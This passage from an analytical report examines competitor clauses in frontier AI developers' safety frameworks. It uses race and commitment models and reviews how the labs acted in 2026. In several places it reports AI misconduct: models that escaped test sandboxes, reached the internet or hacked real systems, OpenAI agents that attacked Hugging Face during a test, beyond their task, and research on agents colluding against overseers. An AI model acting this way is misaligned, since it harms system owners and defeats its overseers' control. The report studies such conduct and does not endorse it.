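| xAI | No clause | Possibly what counts as acceptable risk | None specific to rivals | Not named | No duty | No promise |
| Microsoft | None in the thresholds | Possibly the measured uplift | No baseline named | Not covered in the thresholds | Not covered in the thresholds | Not in the thresholds |
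| Amazon | Publicly available tools, which may include rivals' models | Whether a model crosses the weapons and hacking thresholds | Uplift must go beyond those tools | Not covered in the thresholds | Not covered in the thresholds | Not in the thresholds |

Two of the seven developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have explicit clauses that let them lower their safeguards because a rival's are weak. Anthropic's existing protections don't depend on rivals, but a rival's progress can end Anthropic's duty to delay. Meta's tests and Amazon's thresholds may indirectly loosen those companies' requirements, and Microsoft's could loosen too, depending on the baseline it uses.

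Only Anthropic has a clause that can raise its safeguards because a rival does better. This is partly because of how marginal risk works. A company's marginal risk is usually about as high as its absolute risk when every rival is careful, so the company has to meet its normal standard, but it may be lower when rivals are careless. A clause based on marginal risk can therefore relax a company's normal standard but will rarely raise it. A company that wants to go above its normal standard when rivals do better needs to make a separate promise, as Anthropic has.

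Only OpenAI must publicly acknowledge every use of its clause. Anthropic must publish a comparison with competitors in only some cases where it relies on marginal risk. Meta's reports could reveal a rival's influence, but Meta doesn't have to point it out.

### What surveys of frameworks miss

METR's survey of twelve frameworks doesn't include competitor clauses among its nine common elements. It counts companies that have conditions for halting deployment and development, whether or not a rival's conduct can relax those conditions. For example, it counts both Google DeepMind and OpenAI as having conditions for halting development, although Google can accept weaker security for a model in development because of rivals.

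The survey is also out of date on this point because it covers Anthropic's version 2.2, Google's version 3.0, Meta's original framework and an earlier xAI document, all of which the companies have since replaced. In the newer versions, Anthropic replaced its loosening clause with conditional promises to delay, Meta made its risk ratings depend less on rivals, and xAI dropped its numerical limits.

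The October 2025 count by Williams and colleagues is the better check because they looked specifically for references to competitors' risk. It covers six developers, the same ones as in the table except xAI. Microsoft's thresholds alone would not have revealed such a reference, since they neither mention competitors nor specify a baseline that includes competitors' models. The count puts OpenAI's detailed procedure in the same category as a passing or implicit reference, so it shows how common the idea was but not how much freedom each company had to act on it.

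## Do competitor clauses speed up a race or slow it down?

A competitor clause can slow a race if it convinces developers that rivals will match their restraint, or speed it up if it lets every developer lower its safeguards to match the least careful one. The current clauses probably do little of either. Anthropic's promises to delay will seldom apply, and OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its safeguards, though Google DeepMind's clause has fewer limits.

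### A game between two developers

Two frontier developers, A and B, are about to cross a dangerous capability threshold. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back until its safeguards are ready or to proceed. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

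This is an assurance game. Each developer prefers to hold back if the other does (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), but not if the other doesn't (0 rather than 2).

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4p to A, and proceeding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A does better by holding back only if 4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3. If A thinks B is 60% likely to hold back, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from proceeding, so it proceeds. B reasons the same way about A, so both proceed and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would have got if both had held back.

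In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, give the general form of this rule, which depends on p and the four payoffs. Under the rule, the more a developer would lose by holding back alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back too. If A lost 2 points by holding back alone, instead of getting 0, p would have to exceed 80%. Heavy spending can increase that loss, because a company must pay for its computers whether or not it has a new model to sell. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

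The rule assumes each company has only two options and understands perfectly what the other is doing. Askell and colleagues also assume at least a moderate advantage from being first. They think a one-off game makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. Very fast progress would leave less time to do either.

A competitor clause can help in this game by raising p. If A credibly promises to hold back when B does, B has more reason to hold back, which gives A more reason to trust B. Askell and colleagues describe how trust can build in this way and warn that distrust can too. A would want to keep its promise, so the promise doesn't need to be legally binding. But an unconditional promise would work just as well if B believed it, because B would get 4 by holding back and only 3 by proceeding. The condition's only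 role is to protect A if B proceeds.

### When proceeding alone pays more

If the payoff for proceeding alone rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay the same, proceeding is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Holding back is better only if 4p > 3p + 2, which requires p > 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would proceed, to get 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. If A promised to hold back unconditionally, B would proceed and leave A with nothing.

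A binding conditional promise can solve this problem. Suppose A commits to hold back if B does, and to proceed otherwise. B can no longer get 5, because A will copy B's choice, so B gets 4 by holding back or 2 by proceeding. If both developers bind themselves in this way and both hold back, neither can gain by switching to a different rule. But the promise must be binding, because otherwise A could break it once B has held back and get 5, and B would foresee this.

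*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of committing to a conditional choice to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about it in 1956. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching to a different program. The theory can also apply to institutions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts company bylaws as a possible commitment device.

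Two promises of "I hold if you hold" are circular, so they are equally consistent with both sides holding back and with both proceeding. Tennenholtz's solution was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so changing a single comma would defeat it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a more robust program, which proceeds unless it can prove that the other will hold back. Two such programs both hold back, provided they can search through long enough proofs. This is because a proof that they will hold back would itself cause them to do so, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that in this situation such a proof must exist.

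The opposite program holds back unless it can prove that the other will proceed. Two such programs both proceed, by the same logic with the actions swapped, even though this rule sounds friendlier.

The two programs put the burden of proof where Anthropic and OpenAI put it. Anthropic doesn't have to delay unless it has strong evidence about its rivals, while OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Rivals can't exploit the first program, and the second never exploits a careful rival, which carries over reasonably well to the companies' frameworks. The surprising results about pairs of programs don't carry over, because they require each side to prove how the other will act, and no one can derive a company's future decisions from its safety framework.

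Companies' promises could be compatible even if they are worded differently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the proof-seeking program cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. The small chance of unconditional cooperation matters because two programs that only simulated each other would never finish. Companies might likewise need some restraint that doesn't depend on what others do, so that the others have something to respond to.

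### Which clauses qualify?

For a company's conditional promise to work in the prisoner's dilemma, rivals must be able to read it and see whether the company is keeping it. The company's restraint must really depend on theirs, and it must be unable to back out after they have held back. Rivals can read every published clause, but no clause stops a company from backing out, because each company can revise its own framework.

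Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors comes closest, but it depends on what rivals have achieved, not on what they are willing to do. Two companies with this policy could both have highly capable models before either can make a strong safety argument. Neither would then have to delay, because the other has no such argument. Both would proceed, even though each has promised to be careful if the other is. Tennenholtz's programs would have detected that they matched and held back. A clause could work similarly if the company promised to delay for as long as every rival at its level had made the same promise and was keeping it.

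Anthropic's other promise to delay applies when it is in the lead. It depends on rivals' position, not on how careful they are, so a rival can end Anthropic's restraint under this promise by catching up. In its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Under that promise, a careful rival's progress is a reason for OpenAI to stop racing.

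OpenAI's newer loosening clause works more like a threat. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a careless rival gets 5 if OpenAI holds back and 2 if OpenAI matches it completely. To deter carelessness, OpenAI's response must cut the rival's payoff from 5 to below 4, more than a third of the drop that full matching would cause. OpenAI's own conditions limit how far it can loosen its safeguards. That keeps the clause from doing much harm, but it also means the response could easily be too mild to deter anyone.

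Google DeepMind doesn't promise any particular response, so a rival can't predict how its conduct will affect Google's safeguards. Anthropic's matching clause doesn't require a delay, but it could encourage rivals to adopt safeguards that annoy customers, since Anthropic would try to match them if the burden was comparable.

### One careless rival out of five

Anthropic's promise about safe competitors applies only if all the relevant competitors are safe. If five competitors each have an independent 90% chance of being safe, as in the earlier example, all five are safe only 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, this promise would not require Anthropic to delay, even if it had perfect information about its competitors.

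The 59% figure is also below the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game. If one careless company is enough to spoil the benefit of holding back, a developer with those payoffs would proceed even though each of its five rivals is 90% likely to hold back. It would hold back with three such rivals, since the probability that all of them hold back is 73%, but proceed with four, since the probability is then just under 66%.

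The duty would apply much more often, 92% of the time, if it took effect when at least four of the five rivals were safe. Anthropic would then sometimes have to delay while a careless company went ahead. This could be acceptable if that company was small, but it could be dangerous if that company was the strongest of the five.

If the companies' safety were perfectly correlated, the 59% would rise to 90%. But the problem would get worse if more companies adopted the clause. If all six had it, one careless company could release the other five from their duty at once.

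### How small increases add up

Marginal risk tests can fail more gradually. Suppose existing models together pose a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and each developer may release a model that adds no more than 20% to the existing risk. If each release adds the full 20%, the first raises the risk to 1.2% and the second to 1.44%. After five releases the risk is about 2.5 times the original level (1.2⁵), and after thirteen it is more than ten times, although every developer has passed the test.

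*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily produce such exponential growth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends expressing the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. An absolute limit of 0.2 percentage points per release would slow the growth here, with the risk reaching at most 2% after five releases and 3.6% after thirteen. To stop the growth, developers would need a limit on the total risk or a baseline that stays at the original 1%. With a 20% allowance over that fixed baseline, the second release would already exceed the 1.2% limit.

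OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than its rival prevents one version of this chain, in which two developers take turns weakening their safeguards. In the earlier example of a rival whose safeguards fail against 40% of attackers, OpenAI could let its own failure rate rise to 39%. If the rival had made the same promise, it couldn't cite OpenAI's change to justify weakening its safeguards further, because it would already be the less protective of the two.

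A third company without such a promise could restart the process. If its safeguards failed against 60% of attackers, the other two might both weaken theirs until they failed against 59%. They could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer's, but not below it.

The promise also compares safeguards rather than total danger. If OpenAI's next model could do twice as much harm as the rival's, and its safeguards failed 39% of the time instead of 40%, the remaining risk would still be almost twice as high. OpenAI's other condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, limits risk better. It could stop the chain if OpenAI added up all the increases since a fixed date. If OpenAI assessed each adjustment separately, five increases of 20% might each look tolerable. OpenAI's announcement of the clause doesn't specify a baseline.

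### What models of the race show

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a single race to build a very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, is how much a team minds losing to a rival, and it is the same for every team.

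If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. The leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing by winning by a wider margin.

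Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead is nearly the same, since it must delay until it can show that the risk is under control or until it loses its lead. A selfish leader in this model would do much the same without any promise. But the model doesn't include agreements or retaliation, so it can't show whether a conditional promise would lead the teams to a better outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, do allow for retaliation. Their two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more capable of them gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The result depends on how large the risk is:

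- **Low risk:** The firms race, and each earns more when both race than when both hold back.
- **Intermediate risk:** Racing and holding back can each sustain themselves, but both firms prefer to hold back.
- **High risk:** Constant racing can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, the intermediate range of the risk measure runs from 0.5 to 1. At 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

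If this model is roughly right, competitor clauses matter mainly when risk is intermediate and the situation resembles the assurance game. In that range, the threat to race forever after any breach can keep both firms from racing. The threat is credible because racing after a breach would be in the threatening firm's own interest. No clause would persuade the firms to hold back when risk is low, and they need less persuading when it is high. But the model has only two firms, which care only about profit, and their choices don't affect the pace of safety research. It therefore can't be used to test Anthropic's argument that a careful company loses its ability to do such research when it pauses.

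*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs and estimates what happens if only one slows down. When all three race, they spend half their computing power on making models more capable. They get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

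This partly supports Anthropic's case against pausing alone, since one lab acting alone achieves far less than all three together. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In Gan's example, the rivals slow down too, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. With a smaller prize for winning, the rivals might respond to a little restraint by speeding up. In the model, each lab also has its own safety knowledge, so nobody else suffers if a careful lab falls behind.

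Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would devote half their computing power to research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up. Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it, so they can't punish a lab that breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict Gan because they assume that firms can punish a breach. Whether a conditional promise can hold therefore depends on how quickly real companies could notice a breach and respond.

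Gan finds that more competitors usually mean more danger, as do Armstrong and colleagues. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. With more labs, it would also be less likely that every rival is safe, so Anthropic's promise would apply less often as the race became more dangerous.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier ones, which suggests that people respond to each other's restraint. Players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This is a worry for promises that apply only to the leader, because they don't bind the companies most tempted to cut corners. However, company managers may behave differently from players in a simplified game.

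The payoffs are also open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the game above, suppose A values proceeding alone at 5 but has ignored a 40% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the gain. The true value is then 3, and if the other payoffs are right, the game is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Better evidence about the danger could slow such a race more than improving the clause would.

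### Reassurance or the lowest standard?

The best case for competitor clauses is that they give rivals more reason to believe a company's promise, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that protects it from careless rivals. A promise to hold back even if others don't does nothing to reassure rivals who expect the company to break it. Anthropic hopes that commitments like its own may help avoid an unintended "race to the bottom" if other developers also make their safety work visible.

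Such clauses can also give rivals a commercial reason to be visibly safe. If OpenAI and every other relevant competitor could prove that their models were safe, Anthropic would have to meet their standard before continuing, which might slow it down. But one company's proof matters only if all the others have proved their models safe too. The incentive is therefore weakest when rivals are least likely to be safe, which is when the industry most needs it. With five rivals, if each of the other four has a 90% chance of being safe, a given company's proof would make the difference 66% of the time. If each has only a 50% chance, it would do so 6% of the time.

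The argument against competitor clauses is that they can turn one company's carelessness into permission for everyone else. A clause does little harm if it only admits that the careful companies would have proceeded anyway, but it could do a lot if some of them would otherwise have held back. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint made a difference of 18 percentage points.

Most of the benefit of competitor clauses comes from promises to do more when rivals are careful, and most of the harm comes from permission to do less when they aren't. Anthropic's conditional delay commitments take the first, better form, but they require so much evidence that they will rarely reassure anyone. A clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards is harder to justify as a way to slow a race. In an assurance game, a believable promise to keep strong safeguards would reassure rivals just as well without such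 a clause. In a prisoner's dilemma, the clause could deter rivals from being careless, but only if the company was prepared to loosen its safeguards substantially.

None of these promises would work on a rival that would rather race than have everyone hold back. Karnofsky suspects that some companies not far behind the frontier have this preference. A condition would at least free a careful company from having to hold back while such a rival raced ahead.

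### What rivals can't see

A developer can respond only to rival conduct it knows about. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development and models stay hidden for six months, that firm gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed. In the intermediate range of risk, the firms can keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

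Companies can also disagree about who is ahead. If company A believes company B is about to catch up, and B believes the same of A, neither has clear evidence of a lead, and a promise like Anthropic's would bind neither. A company that judges its own lead has an interest in underestimating it, because a smaller lead gives it more freedom to proceed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 1, a leader that mistook a lead of 0.4 for 0.2 would choose half as much safety, raising the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

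Honest mistakes about a rival's safeguards can be just as damaging. Suppose two careful companies each have a 10% chance per quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has broken its promise, and that either mistake sets off a race. The chance that their restraint survives a year is (0.9 × 0.9)⁴, or 43%. Fudenberg and Koh's threat to race forever after any breach would probably lead to a permanent race within that year. Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness can keep a misunderstanding from destroying trust, but forgiveness also gives a real cheat more time.

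More information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows and 67% when everyone does, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety precautions. Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, found in experiments that computer programs playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The researchers regard this cooperation as a danger because they were studying whether AI agents might collude against their overseers, but rival companies could benefit from the same effect.

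The difference again depends on whether the players can respond to each other. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information about capability only to decide how hard to race. In the later models, players can make their restraint depend on what they learn about each other. Companies should therefore probably prioritize sharing evidence about their safeguards, which rivals need in order to trust them. Learning that a competitor is close behind is useful only if the companies also have a way to slow down together. Secrecy may also get worse as competition intensifies, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts.

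An outside judge could solve several of these problems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a "mutual auditor" that would test the models of all participating developers. If any developer's model failed, all of them would pause certain research and development. This is the opposite of a loosening clause, because a rival's failure would lead to more caution. A developer whose model failed would also lose less ground by stopping, so it would have less reason to hide the result. But a company that was falling behind might welcome a failure, since it would delay the leaders too.

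*Who Can Say No?* also calls for contracts that let an outsider impose a halt. It cites the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites as evidence that even bitter rivals have accepted checks of this kind. Antitrust law is an additional obstacle for companies that compete in the same market. Under the mutual-auditor arrangement, one firm's failed test would reduce another firm's output, which might look like an agreement to restrict production. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that a pause to comply with a legal requirement wouldn't violate antitrust law.

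## What did companies do in 2026 when safety and competition conflicted?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back frontier models in the second half of 2026, citing safety. Neither used a rival's carelessness to justify being less cautious. No developer appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause that year, so these cases are better evidence of how companies behave than of how the clauses work.

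OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so if it has kept that promise, the lack of an announcement means it hasn't used the clause. Google DeepMind has no such duty and could have used its clause unnoticed. At Anthropic, a duty to delay can lapse without the company invoking anything, so its Risk Reports are the place to look for evidence that this has happened.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

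Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the new policy. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, fell short of the automated-research threshold, and it rated the catastrophic risk from automated R&D as "very low". It gave the same rating to both marginal risk and absolute risk, here defined as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A rival's carelessness can't reduce absolute risk under this definition, so Anthropic didn't need marginal risk to justify going ahead.

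The evidence for the rating was thin. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal test of research ability. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so the test no longer settled the question. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none thought the model would probably become able to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

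Sixteen people estimated how much the model raised productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. The threshold's February wording could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity, which the median estimate already met. Sixteen people's impressions are weak evidence, and Anthropic settled on the stricter reading in April, but the result shows how much the definition affected whether the model met the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating.

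Competition also entered Anthropic's reasoning through its argument that its work passed a cost-benefit test because it kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy. If it stopped being a frontier company, it said, it would lose "a hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity". Anthropic expects this argument to matter more if risks rise. Relying on it doesn't by itself require approval by the Board and the LTBT, whereas relying heavily on marginal risk does.

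Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable, unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one group of incidents, three Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

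Anthropic again concluded that it hadn't crossed the automated-research threshold, though METR thought it plausible that its July models had. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (Lü, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on 449 problems from Anthropic's own research. Anthropic estimates that a true replacement for its technical staff would score at least 85%. The article also gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so scores on this test don't always rise from one model to the next.

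Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development overall. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes heavy internal use of the model for writing software and automating engineering. Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but doesn't reduce the risk of the model speeding up AI research too much.

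Anthropic may have held back Model 2 for reasons other than safety. Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model might be too dangerous to release, help competitors move faster, or be too specialised for internal work. He also thinks the modest uptake of Fable 5, the most advanced model on general sale, gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hold Model 2 back. Lü reports that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of what American companies spent on Anthropic's models.

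One of the worst lapses in the August report was an accident unrelated to competition. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors. The Next Web covered the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting also turned off logging, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. A later review found no evidence of misuse. Anthropic promises to maintain filters of this kind whatever its competitors do, so removing every competitor clause wouldn't have prevented the lapse.

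### OpenAI slows Astra, then releases it

OpenAI's clearest conflict between safety and speed concerned Astra. On 7 August, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some of the work and slowed the rest. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating, which it had never given a model before. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company then released the model with stronger safeguards.

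OpenAI's new monitoring takes up computing capacity that a rival without such monitoring would keep for research or customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20% of computing. If that means 20% on top of what the work itself needs, the same chips can do about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2).

OpenAI also delayed the training of its most powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates the delay to September and says it was triggered by an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had already reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running models that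 developers don't yet trust. The two reports could describe separate delays or a single one that continued into the autumn.

OpenAI could have tried to use section 4.3 to justify the release. That summer, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also escaped their test environments, and some had hacked real systems. Section 4.3 requires that rivals' models lack safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, and these incidents don't show that. A company looking for an excuse could still have cited them, but OpenAI defended the release by the strength of its own protections. This is mildly encouraging, unless OpenAI quietly took rivals' models into account under section 4.2.

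### Four measures in one essay

Anthropic announced its largest voluntary delays on 30 November, in the essay where Amodei also set out his principles for legislation. The four measures it announced differ in what they stop and for how long.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fall short of what more capable models need |
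| Limited internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for the next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of model weights and the quality of alignment |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement |

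Press reports often confused the training delay with the release pause. Six weeks is the minimum delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a vast body of data. The release pause has no end date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the release pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the training delay accurately, but under a headline about a release.

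A release pause loses Anthropic sales of models it has already built, whereas a model that started pretraining in November wouldn't have reached customers for some time anyway. The release pause addresses misuse by customers, but only the limit on internal use and the waiting period restrict what Anthropic does with a powerful model inside the company, where automated AI research would take place. None of the measures affects models already on sale, including the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier.

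### Did the policy require Anthropic to wait?

Anthropic didn't say that Appendix A required any of these measures. Even if its November filing meant that a highly capable model was imminent, Anthropic would have struggled to show that no competitor would soon catch up, because Google and OpenAI were releasing strong models throughout the autumn. Its policy leaves it free to pause in other cases.

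The release pause fits better with Anthropic's unconditional promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include misuse classifiers. If more capable models need better classifiers to give the same protection, Anthropic arguably had to wait, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic gave much the same reason for the pause but did not cite the policy.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the pretraining delay wasn't a response to any particular incident, and that he wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than Appendix A because it has no condition about competitors, though it is only a statement in an essay by the CEO.

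These measures count against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down after dropping its old pledge. But Anthropic alone decides when to resume, so they don't replace what the pledge offered. Amodei wrote that the company could extend the pretraining delay if its progress on safety and security by January was unsatisfactory, but he gave no measure of progress that outsiders could check. Under version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic could have resumed only once the missing safeguards were in place.

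### Why did Anthropic hold back?

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

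Amodei treated another company's failure as evidence about a technology they share, and so as a reason for his own company to be more cautious. Under a loosening clause, the same failure counts as evidence that extra caution by others would achieve little. Both inferences can be valid, because a rival's accident may show that the danger is greater than anyone thought and also that one company can't remove it.

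Amodei may have been sincere about his stated reasons and also had others. Anthropic had become a public company on 19 November. That day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei also wanted Congress to adopt his proposals, and he called the voluntary measures a demonstration of Anthropic's belief in them. He would have had reason to make the same announcement on grounds of conscience, reputation or lobbying, so it is impossible to tell from the announcement how much each mattered.

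Nolan mentions another possible reason for the delays. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them by 30 November, but on 5 December it and OpenAI said jointly that both had found weaknesses in cryptography and restricted access to the findings. Amodei didn't connect these findings with the delays in his explanation.

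### What did the delay cost?

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do serious damage. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one day's opening price isn't enough to show why investors bought. They may have thought the delay would do little harm, taken it as a hint that Anthropic had something very powerful, expected laws that would slow its rivals too, or reacted to the weekend's rumours.

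In recent months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes those teams as dedicated to pushing the frontier. Moving these people may be a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, because people who can train frontier models are scarce and Anthropic will miss their work long after pretraining begins.

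If short delays really do set a developer back very little, restraint becomes easier to sustain. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that held back alone got 0, so it needed to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back too. Suppose a brief delay does so little harm that holding back alone is worth 1.5. Holding back is then better whenever 4p + 1.5(1 − p) > p + 2, so the developer needs to be only one-third sure. Even companies that don't trust each other much might therefore manage a series of short delays.

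That reasoning doesn't extend to a long delay. Six weeks is too short for customers to move in large numbers, and Anthropic could spend that time selling models it had just launched. During a year-long delay, it would have to keep paying for computing capacity while its products aged. Lü reports that investors were already asking about cheap competition from China, where, on the day of the August Risk Report, Zhipu released a model that came close to Fable 5 at programming. No frontier developer went through a delay that long in 2026. The release pause might become one if the classifiers prove hard to improve.

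### How rivals responded

OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal, but not a matching delay. Its CEO, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the company's website. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, summarises the two principles they proposed: there should be evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold.

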